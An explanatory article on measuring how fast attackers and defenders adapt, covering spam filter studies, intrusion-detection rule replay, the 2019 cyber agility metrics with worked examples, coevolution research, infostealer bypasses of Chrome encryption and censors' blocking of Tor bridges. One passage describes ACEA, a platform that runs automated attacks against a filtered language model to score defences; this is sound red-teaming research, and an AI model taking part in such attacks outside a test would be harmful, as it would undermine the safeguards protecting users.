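# Measuring the pace of attacker-defender arms races

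## What the pace of an arms race is and why it is measured

An attacker-defender arms race is a contest in which each side keeps changing its methods in response to the other. In computer security, attackers try to get past barriers that defenders build and repair. They may send a fraudulent email, malicious software, or a request that an AI system should refuse. The pace of the race covers how often the methods change, how long one side takes to catch up with the other, and how much each change affects the result. Researchers measure it because a score from a single moment, such as the share of attacks a product stops today, is a poor guide to next year's score.

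Email spam is the arms race most people know firsthand. Early spam filters set aside messages that contained telltale words. Spammers dropped or disguised those words, filter makers wrote rules to catch the disguises, and spammers found new ones. This exchange has continued since the late 1990s.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues traced part of this exchange in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), using SpamAssassin, a free filter with several hundred rules. Each rule checks for one trait of spam, such as a misspelt drug name, and adds points to the message's score. The filter labels a message spam if its score passes a set total, usually 5. The researchers took six releases from 2002 to 2009 and ran each on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For five of the six, the rules new in that release matched less and less of the spam that arrived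 after it came out. The exception was the 2009 release, which had not been out for long. The January 2007 release was the best match of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers notice when a filter has begun to detect them. The curves alone do not establish this, since rules written from last year's spam would fit that spam best even if spammers changed for other reasons. Data on single techniques are better evidence, but the results are mixed. A malformed Outlook message identifier appeared in 23% of spam before the 2003 release began to detect it and in 1% afterwards, while illegal characters in the subject line went from 1% to 5% after detection began. Sullivan, whom Guerra and colleagues cite, analysed 2,500 messages in 2004 and concluded that spam changes slowly and that its volatility is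 a myth.

### Attacks, defences and generations

Much of the vocabulary for measuring arms races comes from *Metrics Towards Measuring Cyber Agility* (Mireles, Ficke and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a defence as the tools and people protecting a system at a given time, and an attack as the tools, tactics and routes of entry in use against that system, together with the people using them. It measures time in steps, usually of a day or an hour.

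A generation is a version of an attack or defence that differs from the one before it. In an example from Mireles and colleagues, a team runs version 10.1.2 of a detection program through January and installs version 10.1.3 on 1 February. January is one defence generation, and the next begins on 1 February. A new member joining the team would also start a new generation. The change need not be a response to the opponent. Mireles and colleagues first used the term "adaptation" but switched to "generation" on a reviewer's advice, because defenders also update for reasons unconnected with any attack.

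Effectiveness is how well a defence works against an attack, from 0 (it fails) to 1 (it succeeds fully). $D_t(A_s)$ is the effectiveness of the defence in force at time $t$ against the attack in use at time $s$. Almost any familiar score can be used. A filter that catches 90 of every 100 spam messages has an effectiveness of 0.9 by its detection rate. If a lower score is better, as with the share of good mail wrongly blocked, one subtracts it from 1. The notation is useful mostly because $t$ and $s$ can differ. With saved copies of old filters and old spam, one can work out how the filter of 2004 would have handled the spam of 2009, or the reverse.

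### What one detection rate leaves out

Defenders usually quote $D_t(A_t)$, the result of testing today's defence against today's attacks. Suppose three mail services test their spam filters in January and again in June, and each keeps a copy of both filters and both months' spam. The figures are invented.

| Effectiveness | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January filter, January spam | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
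| January filter, June spam | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| June filter, January spam | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| June filter, June spam | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Services A and B both report that their filters caught 90% of spam in January and 90% in June. At A, neither the spam nor the filter changed. At B, spammers found methods that cut the January filter's catch rate by 40 percentage points, to 50%, and B's updates brought the rate back to 90% by June. Service C's catch rate fell from 90% to 75%, though it would have fallen further without updates. If C tested its June filter on stored January spam, however, it would catch 98% and wrongly conclude that it was improving against current spam.

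C's test on stored spam is a static evaluation, which tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks made without regard to it. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the specific defence under test. Static evaluations are easy to run and let people compare two filters on the same attacks. They are unreliable as forecasts because real spammers can watch what the new filter blocks and change what they send. Mireles and colleagues also point out that researchers often score anti-malware tools on samples pooled over a whole year, which averages away any changes within that year.

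Gmail's published figures show how little a headline rate reveals. Google (2013) told users that Gmail filtered out "well over 99%" of incoming spam. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, put the share at more than 99.9% for spam, malware and phishing (email that impersonates a trusted sender to steal from the reader). The published figure has not changed since then. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives "more than 99.9%" for phishing and malware only, and Google's current product page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, gives the same figure for all three.

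The 99.9% block rate does not show how much was changing. Wen reports that a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before, that users reported 35% fewer scams than in the same month a year earlier, and that a second wave usually follows as attackers adjust. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam has only 0.1% left to stop, so it cannot block 20% more of the same stream of mail. Wen gives no baseline for the 20%, so the volume of spam may have grown, or the gain may belong to one component of the filter.

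Rounding makes this worse. According to its product page, Google blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If that is 99.91% of the total, about 9,000 a minute get through, and if it is 99.99%, about 1,000 do. Both percentages fit the same published phrase, even though users would receive nine times as much spam in the first case.

Rates can also have different denominators. Somanchi (2015) wrote in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox. This is a share of the inbox, so it depends on how much spam people send as well as how much the filter stops. For a user with 1,000 wanted messages and a filter that stops 99.9% of spam, if spammers send 1,000 messages, one arrives and the inbox is about 0.1% spam. If they send 10,000, ten arrive and the inbox is about 1% spam, even though the filter hasn't changed. In an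 interview for Nextgov/FCW's *Army researchers develop metrics for cyber defenders' agility*, Mireles made the same complaint about security products generally, saying that people will say a system catches 90% of attackers, but "the figures don't stack up" from one vendor to the next.

### Updates without progress

Counting updates is no better as a measure, because an update can make a filter worse at catching some kinds of spam. Guerra and colleagues sorted their messages into four groups according to which SpamAssassin releases would have flagged them. In one group, which made up 12% of the archive, the 2002 release flagged 18% of messages and the 2003 release flagged 20%. The releases of 2004, 2005 and 2007 flagged between 0 and 2%, and the 2009 release flagged nearly all.

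The grouping exaggerates the effect, because the algorithm sorted messages by exactly these verdicts. But one can weight the four groups by size and recover each release's approximate detection rate over the whole archive:

| Release | Rules added | Rules removed | Share of archive flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | – | 30% |
| July 2003 | 283 | 347 | 39% |
| June 2004 | 187 | 315 | 35% |
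| June 2005 | 159 | 122 | 44% |
| January 2007 | 367 | 231 | 80% |
| June 2009 | 92 | 253 | 87% |

The 2004 release added 187 rules but flagged less spam than its predecessor. Detection levels are somewhat low for all the releases because the researchers had to switch off every rule that consults an outside blacklist. The 2004 update may still have been an improvement, since filter makers delete rules partly to stop blocking good mail, and an archive containing only spam can't be used to measure that benefit. But the result shows that how often a filter is updated and how much it improves have to be measured separately. Mireles and colleagues likewise concluded, after replaying recorded attacks against a network intrusion detector, that frequent changes are not necessarily effective.

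### The Red Queen

Long before, biologists had seen in fossils that constant change could leave the score unchanged. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published "A New Evolutionary Law", which held that within a group of related species the chance of extinction stays about the same however long a species has already existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, gives the law as a decay curve: of $N_0$ species, $N_0e^{-\lambda t}$ remain after time $t$, with $\lambda$ constant. If evolution improves species, survival would be expected to get easier over time. Van Valen proposed that it doesn't because a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are improving too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who says "it takes all the running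 you can do, to keep in the same place". The law drew objections early on, and Solé describes a rival view in which climate and geology drive most of the change over long periods, while Red Queen effects dominate over short ones.

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, narrowed the idea to pairs of opponents. An adaptation in predators changes the pressure on prey, the prey counter-adapt, and if this continues it may escalate without a stable resting point. One side can have a standing advantage. By their "life-dinner principle", the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other, as when a rabbit is running for its life while the fox is running only for its dinner. They also considered several outcomes: one side may die out, one or both may reach an optimum, or the race may cycle forever. There is some sign of cycling in spam. The share of messages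 that best matched the 2007 rules rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had gone back to a tactic that the 2009 rules covered poorly.

### Three quantities

Service B in the table would therefore want to know how often it and the spammers each come up with new strategies, and how many of those strategies do any good. It would also want to know its lag, meaning how old a spam method must be before the current filter handles it acceptably. Finally, it would want to know how much each new strategy changes the outcome when both sides are using their current methods.

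A defender may update every day and still lag a year behind if the updates address the wrong attacks. In the archive figures above, SpamAssassin lost 4 percentage points with a release that came after 11 months and gained 36 with one that came after 19.

The answers also depend on the time scale. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) separates adaptation during a single incident, learning from one campaign to the next, and investment over months or years. The paper is about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. These agents are one reason for the current interest in pace. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) predicts that they will keep the cycle of attack and repair going, because agents on each side can adapt to the other, and that organisations that cannot afford to update will become more exposed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability,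 From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the capability of both sides as growing, and examines where the trajectory leads instead of who is ahead today.

### Where the 2019 framework came from

According to the U.S. Army, which helped fund the work, the framework of Mireles and colleagues began as Mireles's master's thesis at the University of Texas at San Antonio, supervised by Shouhuai Xu. The work was about "cyber agility", roughly how fast and how effectively a side can change its methods. People in security commonly believed that attackers were more agile than defenders, but they had no agreed way to check.

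Earlier writers had treated agility mostly as a quality. One proposal, the "agility quotient", named six attributes, among them flexibility and innovativeness. Other researchers did have measures involving time, such as the share of a network's computers under hostile control at each moment, or the delay between spotting a hostile machine and blacklisting it. Those describe single moments or single events. Mireles told Nextgov/FCW that the team found no "quantitative number with respect to time" for the interaction between attackers and defenders. (The spam study of 2010 had already tested defences against attacks from other years, though without turning the comparison into general metrics.)

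The proposal has seven metrics for each side, 14 in all. Four concern timing: the interval between generations, the interval until a generation that helps, the time since the opposing move that may have triggered a generation, and the lag. Three concern effectiveness: how well a strategy does against all the opponent's generations, the change from one time step to the next, and the sum of those changes over the full period. For the last two, the attacker's value is the defender's with the sign reversed, so there are 12 separate quantities.

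Mireles and colleagues wanted the metrics to show how far each side changes in response to the other, which changes work, and which side is more active. A defender who can tell attackers apart could then devote the most resources to those who adapt fastest, or estimate how long a new attack will stay usable before an effective defence arrives. All of this depends on stored records of network traffic or program behaviour. A defender may recognise a new attack only months after it happened, and without those records could not test which defences would have stopped it.

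## Deciding what counts as a new generation and testing every defence against every attack

Security teams keep logs, saved traffic and old copies of software. To measure pace, an analyst has to turn these into a dated series of versions for each side, then score each attacker version against each defender version. The analyst also has to choose a time unit, an outcome measure and a rule for when a side has changed. Each choice affects the final figures, sometimes by a factor of 20.

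### Time unit and outcome measure

Mireles and colleagues treat every change as if it happened at the start of a time unit. If the unit is a day, two updates on the same day count as one, and a morning patch gets the same date as an attack that afternoon. The unit therefore has to be short enough that separate changes fall in different units.

Dates also depend on whose defence the analyst is measuring. Snort is a free intrusion detection system that compares network traffic with a list of rules describing known attacks. Paying subscribers get new rules at once, and registered users get them 30 days later, so the same rules start a new generation on two different dates.

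The outcome measure has to run from 0 to 1, but not every such measure is useful. Asad, Adhikari and Gashi (2023), in *A perspective–retrospective analysis of diversity...*, tested Snort on a 2017 recording with 456,752 harmless connections and 2,216 malicious ones. A detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 99.5% of these correctly. They therefore used two measures, the share of malicious connections that Snort flags and the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. From the 2019 rules to the 2020 rules, the first rose by more than 19% and the second fell by 1.6%. Given the counts in the recording, Snort caught at most about 420 more malicious connections and flagged roughly 7,000 more harmless ones. An analyst who looked only at the detection rate would record a large improvement and miss the increase in false alarms.

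A defence can also score well because of work that something else did. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that runs automated attacks on a language model protected by a separate filter. In one run of thirty rounds, the attacker obtained nothing, so the defence scored a perfect 1.000. But the filter had blocked nothing, because the model itself refused all thirty requests. A second score, which counted only the rounds in which the filter blocked or altered something, was 0.000. An analyst has to decide whether "the defence" means the filter alone or the filter and model together, since changing the model would alter the first score and might leave the second at zero.

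Shen and colleagues also run blocked attacks on the model, but withhold its answers, to find out how strong each attack was. If they only recorded that the filter had stopped an attack, they couldn't tell whether it was weak or dangerous.

### Version numbers and dated events

For a software tool, the simplest rule is to count each new version number as a generation. Mireles and colleagues did this for Snort and got 18 generations over 1,294 days, or one about every 76 days. But Snort consists of an engine, which reads the traffic, and rule files, which change much more often. Asad and colleagues kept the engine fixed and varied the rule files, using 20 files collected between May and July 2017 at intervals of two to five days. A generation of Snort therefore lasts about 76 days if one counts engine versions, but only three or four days if one counts rule files.

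The finer count includes many changes that had no effect on detection of the attacks under test. Snort's detection rate on the 2017 recording barely changed between rule files from the same year. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, found that developers never modify most detection rules and delete only a fraction, apart from periodic purges in some rule sets. Each file is therefore largely the previous one with rules added, and a developer could double the number of generations by releasing the same additions in batches half the size.

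Attacks rarely have version numbers, but researchers studying a contest can use its dates instead. Mireles and colleagues used recordings from the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and counted each year as one attack generation. The dates are certain, but this rule allows at most one new generation a year, even if attackers change more often.

Mireles and colleagues took their other recordings from honeypots, decoy computers that attract and record attacks. These recordings had no natural dividing points, so the researchers counted every day as a new attack generation. The interval between attack generations is therefore one day by definition and gives no information about the attackers. The researchers left two of their metrics out of the honeypot analysis because both need well-defined generations of both attacks and defences.

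### The grid

The grid is a table with a row for every defence generation and a column for every attack generation. To fill it in, the analyst replays each stored attack against each stored defence and records the outcome.

The worked example in the coming sections uses a small grid. Its timeline follows one in Mireles and colleagues' 2019 paper, but the effectiveness values are invented. Time runs from $t = 0$ to $T = 6$. New defence generations begin at $t = 0$, 3 and 4, and new attack generations at $t = 0$, 4 and 6. Each generation is named after its start time, so $D_3$ is the defence that begins at $t = 3$.

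| | $A_0$ (in use $t$ = 0–3) | $A_4$ (in use $t$ = 4–5) | $A_6$ (in use $t$ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_0$ (in force $t$ = 0–2) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| $D_3$ (in force $t$ = 3) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| $D_4$ (in force $t$ = 4–6) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Only four of the nine pairings took place. $D_0$ faced $A_0$ (0.60), $D_3$ faced $A_0$ (0.55), and $D_4$ faced first $A_4$ (0.70) and then $A_6$ (0.40). Replay is needed to get values for the other five. One pairs the latest defence with an earlier attack ($D_4$ against $A_0$), and four pair older defences with later attacks.

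The defence improved, since $D_4$ does better than $D_0$ against all three attacks. The live results still fell from 0.60 at the start to 0.40 at the end, because $A_6$ is a much harder attack for every version of the defence.

Asad and colleagues built a larger table of this kind. They ran two recordings, from July 2017 and February 2018, through about 70 sets of rules dated 2017 to 2020 for Snort and a similar system called Suricata. On the 2017 recording, Suricata's detection rate rose slightly each year. Snort's fell by more than 5% with the 2018 rules and a little further with the 2019 rules, then jumped with the 2020 rules. Researchers usually test old recordings with current rules only, and such a test in 2020 would have missed the dip.

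Replay can also uncover attacks that nobody could have recognised when they arrived. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) stored two years of traffic sent to cloud servers and later tested all of it with Snort rules, including rules published after the traffic arrived. They found attacks on 63 newly published software flaws. For 44% of the flaws, the first recorded attack came before the rule that detects it.

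A single cell of the grid is much less informative. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents a machine-learning detector, reports that Suricata with 50,010 current rules detected nothing in botnet traffic from 2011. Newer defences can therefore miss old attacks, but it is unclear whether the rule writers dropped coverage of this one or never had it. Replaying the same traffic against the rules of 2011 would help to settle that.

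### The threshold rule

Defenders often have stored attacks but don't know when the attackers changed their methods. For this case Mireles and colleagues propose treating the attack in each time unit as a candidate. The attack at time $t'$ counts as a new generation if, for at least one earlier time $t$,

$$D_t(A_t) - D_t(A_{t'}) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In words, one takes an earlier defence, scores it against the attack it faced at the time, and scores it again against the candidate. If the second score is lower by more than $\tau$, the candidate is new.

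In the worked example, $A_4$ lowers the score of $D_3$ from 0.55 to 0.50 and lowers no other earlier score, so its largest drop is 0.05. The largest drop for $A_6$ is 0.30, for instance from 0.60 to 0.30 against $D_0$. If the defender didn't know the attack dates, the choice of $\tau$ would decide how fast the attacker seems to move (the attack at $t = 0$ counts as the first generation throughout):

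| Rule | Attack generations begin at | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known dates | 0, 4, 6 | 3 |
| $\tau = 0.04$ | 0, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| $\tau = 0.10$ | 0, 6 | 6 |
| $\tau = 0.35$ | 0 | none |

With $\tau = 0.04$ the rule marks a new generation at $t = 5$, although the attack hasn't changed since $t = 4$. This happens because the formula compares a candidate with all earlier times but doesn't check whether it differs from the previous attack. An analyst could merge neighbouring attacks that score the same against every stored defence, but this risks merging different attacks that happen to score alike.

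The choice of $\tau$ changes the defence's apparent scores as well as the intervals. With $\tau = 0.10$, $A_4$ no longer counts as a generation, so the grid loses its middle column. If the analyst then assumes that $A_0$ stayed in use until $t = 6$, the defence appears to score 0.80 at $t = 4$ and $t = 5$ instead of 0.70. Its final fall to a score of 0.40 then appears to be a drop of 0.40 instead of 0.30. Any later calculation of lag or impact uses these altered values.

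The threshold rule also has two biases. It counts only attacks that worked better than an earlier one, whereas a version-number rule counts every defence update, including useless ones. Using the threshold rule for attackers and the version-number rule for defenders therefore makes attackers look more efficient, even if both sides waste equally many changes. The threshold rule also accepts a drop from any earlier time, so a longer record gives ordinary fluctuations more chances to cross the threshold. Mireles and colleagues let the analyst choose $\tau$, which should at least exceed the variation in scores when neither side has changed anything.

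### Several attackers at once

Most organisations face many attackers. Mireles and colleagues combine the attackers' timelines into that of one virtual attacker, so that a change by any of them counts as a change by the virtual attacker. They merge several defenders into a virtual defender in a similar way.

The merged attacker changes methods more often than any of its members. In the worked example, one attacker might have introduced $A_4$ and another $A_6$. A hundred attackers who each changed their methods once a year, on different days, would look like one attacker who changed every three or four days. That rate fairly describes what the defender faces, but not how fast any one attacker changes.

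Merging groups of attackers can also make a new generation appear when no group has changed its method. Suppose a filter catches 90% of one group's messages and 50% of another's. If both groups send the same number, the filter catches 70% overall. If the second group then sends three times as many as the first, the rate falls to 60%. That drop of 0.10 would count as a new generation under a threshold of 0.05, though neither group has a new method. Scoring each group separately avoids this, provided the defender can tell them apart.

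### The same table in artificial evolution

Researchers in artificial evolution met this problem more than twenty years before the 2019 framework. They evolve computer programs by repeatedly selecting the best and altering them. In coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, so a flat score is as ambiguous as the unchanged 90% that mail services A and B reported.

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller addressed this in "Tracking the Red Queen" (1995), using simulated pursuers and evaders. They saved the best individual from every generation and, after the run, tested it against the best opponents from earlier generations. They named the method "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. In a table of the results, the diagonal contains the contests between opponents from the same generation. Two scores are comparable only if they share a row or a column, because then the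 two contests have one competitor in common.

CIAO covers only past opponents. Floreano and Nolfi's 1997 "master tournament" also included future ones, by comparing each generation's champion with the champions of all the others. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress against current opponents, historical progress against ancient ones, and global progress against new ones. A population can make local progress for a long time without making global progress. They report that coevolution experiments most often end in a cycle, in which populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies.

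Cycles can't be detected if each program is tested only against its contemporaries. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each round, a language model wrote a new program to beat earlier champions. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors triples, in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer of these triples when new programs trained against up to ten past champions instead of only the latest.

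Kumar and colleagues also used opponents from outside the race. In one experiment, they evolved a specialised program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. A grid whose attacks and defences all come from one contest may likewise overstate how well a defence would do against other attacks.

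Adding up a row of the grid can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes one strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and another that defeats 498. The master tournament ranks the first higher even if it loses to the second. For a defender, the one attack that gets through may be the attack everybody now uses, so the individual cells are worth keeping.

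### Where replay goes wrong

The most basic problem is missing data. The honeypot system that produced Mireles and colleagues' recordings was sometimes switched off, and fast networks carry more traffic than most organisations can store. If the recordings from $t = 4$ and $t = 5$ were missing in the worked example, $A_4$ would be absent from the grid, as it is when $\tau$ is too high.

Other recordings exist but are incomplete. The servers that Pauley and colleagues used accepted connections without answering, so they stored only what the attacker sent unprompted. If an attack's decisive step follows a reply, the recording lacks that step and there is nothing useful to replay. Replay suits detectors that only raise alarms, but defences that intervene are difficult to test this way. Once a defence blocks the first step of an attack, a real attacker would stop or try something else, whereas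 the recording continues unchanged.

A match in a replay may not be a real detection. Some of the rules that Pauley and colleagues tested also matched attempts to guess passwords, which would have made attacks on certain flaws seem to begin earlier than they did. They manually inspected the traffic that matched a rule before its publication and removed the flaws with false matches. Asad and colleagues attribute much of Snort's jump in 2020 to one new rule, which flags connections that lack the usual opening exchange. That rule could also flag a recording that starts partway through a connection, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the replay.

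Even with a perfect recording, replay is a static evaluation because the recorded attack can't adapt to the defence. The people behind $A_0$ never faced $D_4$, so the 0.80 in the grid is closer to an upper limit on how well $D_4$ would do against them than to a forecast. Biologists have the same problem when they revive stored organisms to pair them with past and future opponents. With learned defences, researchers can design new attacks against the defence under test and directly measure how much replay overstates its performance.

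## Timing new strategies

Generation time is the simplest of the 2019 framework's four timing metrics and requires only dates. Effective generation time and triggering time also require the effectiveness values in the grid.

### Generation time

Generation time is the time between two consecutive generations of the same side. If defence generations begin at $t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_\ell$ and attack generations at $t'_0 < t'_1 < \dots < t'_k$, Mireles and colleagues define

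$$GT(D,i) = t_{i+1} - t_i, \qquad GT(A,j) = t'_{j+1} - t'_j.$$

In the worked example, the defender's generation times are 3 (from $D_0$ to $D_3$) and 1 (from $D_3$ to $D_4$). The attacker's are 4 (from $A_0$ to $A_4$) and 2 (from $A_4$ to $A_6$).

Both sides produced three generations in the same period, but the averages are 2 for the defender and 3 for the attacker, which makes the defender look faster. The defender's average is lower only because its last update came at $t = 4$ and the formula ignores the time after that. A defender who released two quick updates and then stopped would keep the same low average indefinitely.

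### Effective generation time

Effective generation time is the time until a side produces a generation that does better against the opponent it faced at the start:

$$EGT(D,i) = \min\{\,t_m - t_i : m > i,\; D_{t_m}(A_{t_i}) > D_{t_i}(A_{t_i})\,\}$$

$$EGT(A,j) = \min\{\,t'_m - t'_j : m > j,\; D_{t'_j}(A_{t'_m}) < D_{t'_j}(A_{t'_j})\,\}$$

One holds the opponent fixed as it was when a generation began and looks for the first later generation that improves on the score at that moment. An improvement is a higher score for the defender and a lower score for the attacker.

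$D_0$ starts against $A_0$ with a score of 0.60. $D_3$ scores only 0.55 against the same attack, but $D_4$ scores 0.80, so the defender's first effective generation time is 4. $D_3$ also starts against $A_0$, and $D_4$ improves on its score one step later, so the second effective generation time is 1.

The attacker must bring the defender's score below the same threshold, 0.60. $A_4$ fails against $D_0$, which scores 0.65. $A_6$ lowers $D_0$'s score to 0.30, so the attacker's first effective generation time is 6. The second is measured from $A_4$ against $D_4$, which scores 0.70. Two steps later, $A_6$ lowers $D_4$'s score to 0.40, so the second effective generation time is 2.

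In its version of this example, the 2019 paper gives the attacker's first value as 6 in the text but 4 in the figure caption. The 6 is correct, since the text also states that the attack at $t = 4$ did no better against $D_0$ than the first attack had. The caption's 4 is the ordinary generation time.

Effective generation time is never shorter than generation time, because the earliest generation that could help is the next one. If the next one does help, as with $D_3$ and $D_4$, the two times are equal.

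If no later generation in the record helps, the value is infinite, even though a longer record might have shown an improvement. If the example had stopped at $t = 5$, the attacker's first value would have been infinite instead of 6. Infinite values can't go into an ordinary average, and leaving them out makes a side look faster than it was, so they need separate statistical treatment.

An infinite value can also mean that the defence was already perfect. If $D_0$ had scored 1 against $A_0$, no later defence could have scored higher, so the defender's first effective generation time would have been infinite.

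The metric has other weaknesses. It counts any improvement, even from 0.60 to 0.601, unless the analyst sets a minimum. It can also count an improvement that comes too late to matter. $D_4$ is much better than $D_0$ against $A_0$, but it arrives at $t = 4$, just as the attacker stops using $A_0$. The defender's two values, 4 and 1, are both times until $D_4$ arrives, so a single good update produced both.

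The definition also starts timing only when the measured side changes, so both of the defender's values concern $A_0$, and neither covers $A_4$ or $A_6$, which arrived later. In their analysis of the DEF CON recordings, Mireles and colleagues instead timed the defender from the date of each attack. By that rule, the defender's effective generation times for $A_4$ and $A_6$ would both be infinite, since the example contains no defence after $D_4$.

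### Triggering time

Triggering time is the time since the opponent's generation that a new generation appears to answer. To find it for a new defence, one compares the new defence with the previous one against every past attack. The attack with the largest improvement is the apparent trigger:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{0 \le t' < t_i}\,[D_{t_i}(A_{t'}) - D_{t_{i-1}}(A_{t'})], \qquad TT(D,i) = t_i - t^*.$$

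For a new attack, one compares it with the previous attack against every past defence, and looks for the largest fall:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{0 \le t < t'_j}\,[D_t(A_{t'_j}) - D_t(A_{t'_{j-1}})], \qquad TT(A,j) = t'_j - t^*.$$

The change must be above zero for a defence and below zero for an attack. Otherwise the triggering time is infinite. The first generation of each side has no value, since there is nothing earlier to compare it with. The worked example gives these changes:

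| New generation | Possible trigger | In use at $t$ = | Change in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_3$ | $A_0$ | 0–2 | 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 |
| $D_4$ | $A_0$ | 0–3 | 0.80 − 0.55 = +0.25 |
| $A_4$ | $D_0$ | 0–2 | 0.65 − 0.60 = +0.05 |
| $A_4$ | $D_3$ | 3 | 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05 |
| $A_6$ | $D_0$ | 0–2 | 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 |
| $A_6$ | $D_3$ | 3 | 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 |
| $A_6$ | $D_4$ | 4–5 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |

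$D_3$ has no trigger, because it did worse than $D_0$ against the only attack so far. Mireles and colleagues take an infinite value to mean that no past attack triggered the change. But the defender could have written $D_3$ to stop $A_0$ and failed. The formula gives the same result for a failed response to an attack as for a change made for some other reason.

$D_4$ does have a trigger, $A_0$, but the attacker used $A_0$ at $t$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The improvement is 0.25 at each of those times, so the triggering time could be 4, 3, 2 or 1. The paper gives no rule for ties. The triggering time is 4 if measured from when the attack first appeared and 1 if measured from when the defender last faced it. Either is defensible, but an analyst has to choose one and state it, because software that returns the first of several equal maxima will otherwise break the tie unnoticed.

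The trigger for $A_4$ is $D_3$, with a triggering time of 1. Only this one of the four results is a single finite number, and it depends on a change of 0.05.

The result for $A_6$ is the strangest because its largest effect is on $D_0$, which the defender had replaced at $t = 3$. The triggering time is therefore 4, 5 or 6, depending on the tie rule. The obvious candidate for the trigger is $D_4$, the defence in force when $A_6$ appeared, which would give a triggering time of 1 or 2. The effect on $D_0$ is larger partly because the previous attack, $A_4$, did so badly against it. The margin is also small, and $D_4$ would have been the trigger if $D_0$ had scored 0.36 against $A_6$ instead of 0.30.

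Restricting the search to the defence in force just before the new attack would fix this case, but it would miss attackers who target old versions that many people still run. Mireles and colleagues suggest another variant, which picks the attack against which the new defence scores highest, whether or not that score is an improvement. This would make $A_0$ the trigger for $D_3$, even though $D_3$ handled $A_0$ worse than its predecessor did.

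### Evidence of a cause

Even a trigger with no ties and a large change would only be a match, not proof that one side was responding to the other. Mireles and colleagues give the example of moving-target defence, in which a defender keeps changing a system's configuration to make attacks harder. This may work especially well against one recent attack without being a response to it. They also note that nobody updated Snort during the DEF CON contests they studied, so changes in the contestants' attacks may have had nothing to do with Snort's rules.

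Dated statements by the people who made the change are better evidence. In July 2024, Google (2024) announced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for malware to steal saved passwords and login cookies from the Chrome browser. That September, BleepingComputer reported that developers of several programs that steal this data were advertising updates that defeated it. The developers of one program, Lumma, announced "a new method of collecting Chrome cookies" in their notes, and an outside researcher confirmed that it worked on the then-current version of Chrome.

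This identifies the trigger without any grid, but the triggering time still depends on which dates one uses. According to CyberInsider's *Malware creators claim they bypassed Chrome's latest cookie protections*, Lumma's developers introduced the method on 12 September and sent it to all customers on 18 September, 44 and 50 days after Google's announcement of 30 July. CyberInsider also says Lumma came first, while BleepingComputer's timeline puts two rival programs, Meduza and WhiteSnake, ahead of it.

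Planned interventions give stronger evidence still, because researchers control when the supposed trigger occurs. Fifield and Tsai (2016) studied such a case in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*. Tor is a network that people use to get around censorship, and its browser comes with a list of entry servers called bridges, which China's national firewall blocks. Working with the browser's developers, the researchers tested new bridges every 20 minutes from China, Iran and the United States, using the American tests to tell blocked bridges from broken ones.

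A new bridge becomes public in stages. Someone files a request in Tor's public tracker, a developer adds the address to the source code, and a new version of the browser comes out. The delay before blocking depends on which stage one counts from:

| Date of blocking | Days since request | Days since addition to code | Days since public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2015 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
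| 29 January 2016 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 23 February 2016 | 30 | 26 | 18 |
| 29 March 2016 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 June 2016 | 57 | 55 | 36 |
| Average | 27 | 24 | 15 |

The controls helped Fifield and Tsai choose between these columns. Four bridges that appeared only in Orbot, the Android version of Tor, stayed reachable throughout, although anyone reading the tracker could have found them. The firewall also never blocked a bridge before its public release. They therefore inferred that the censors learned of bridges from the released browser, which makes 15 days the relevant average.

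*Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) continued the tests and reports that the trigger then changed. From October 2016, the firewall was blocking new bridges before their release. It blocked one batch about four weeks early, so a triggering time measured from release would be negative.

To find the new trigger, Fifield and colleagues put two new bridges in the browser's source code but marked one as a comment, which a computer ignores. The firewall blocked the normal one in October. It blocked the other on 4 December, two days after a developer removed the comment mark. The researchers reasoned that a person would have blocked both, and concluded that a program was reading the file. A person might also have waited after reading in the comment that the bridge was not yet in use, but either way the source code is the likely trigger.

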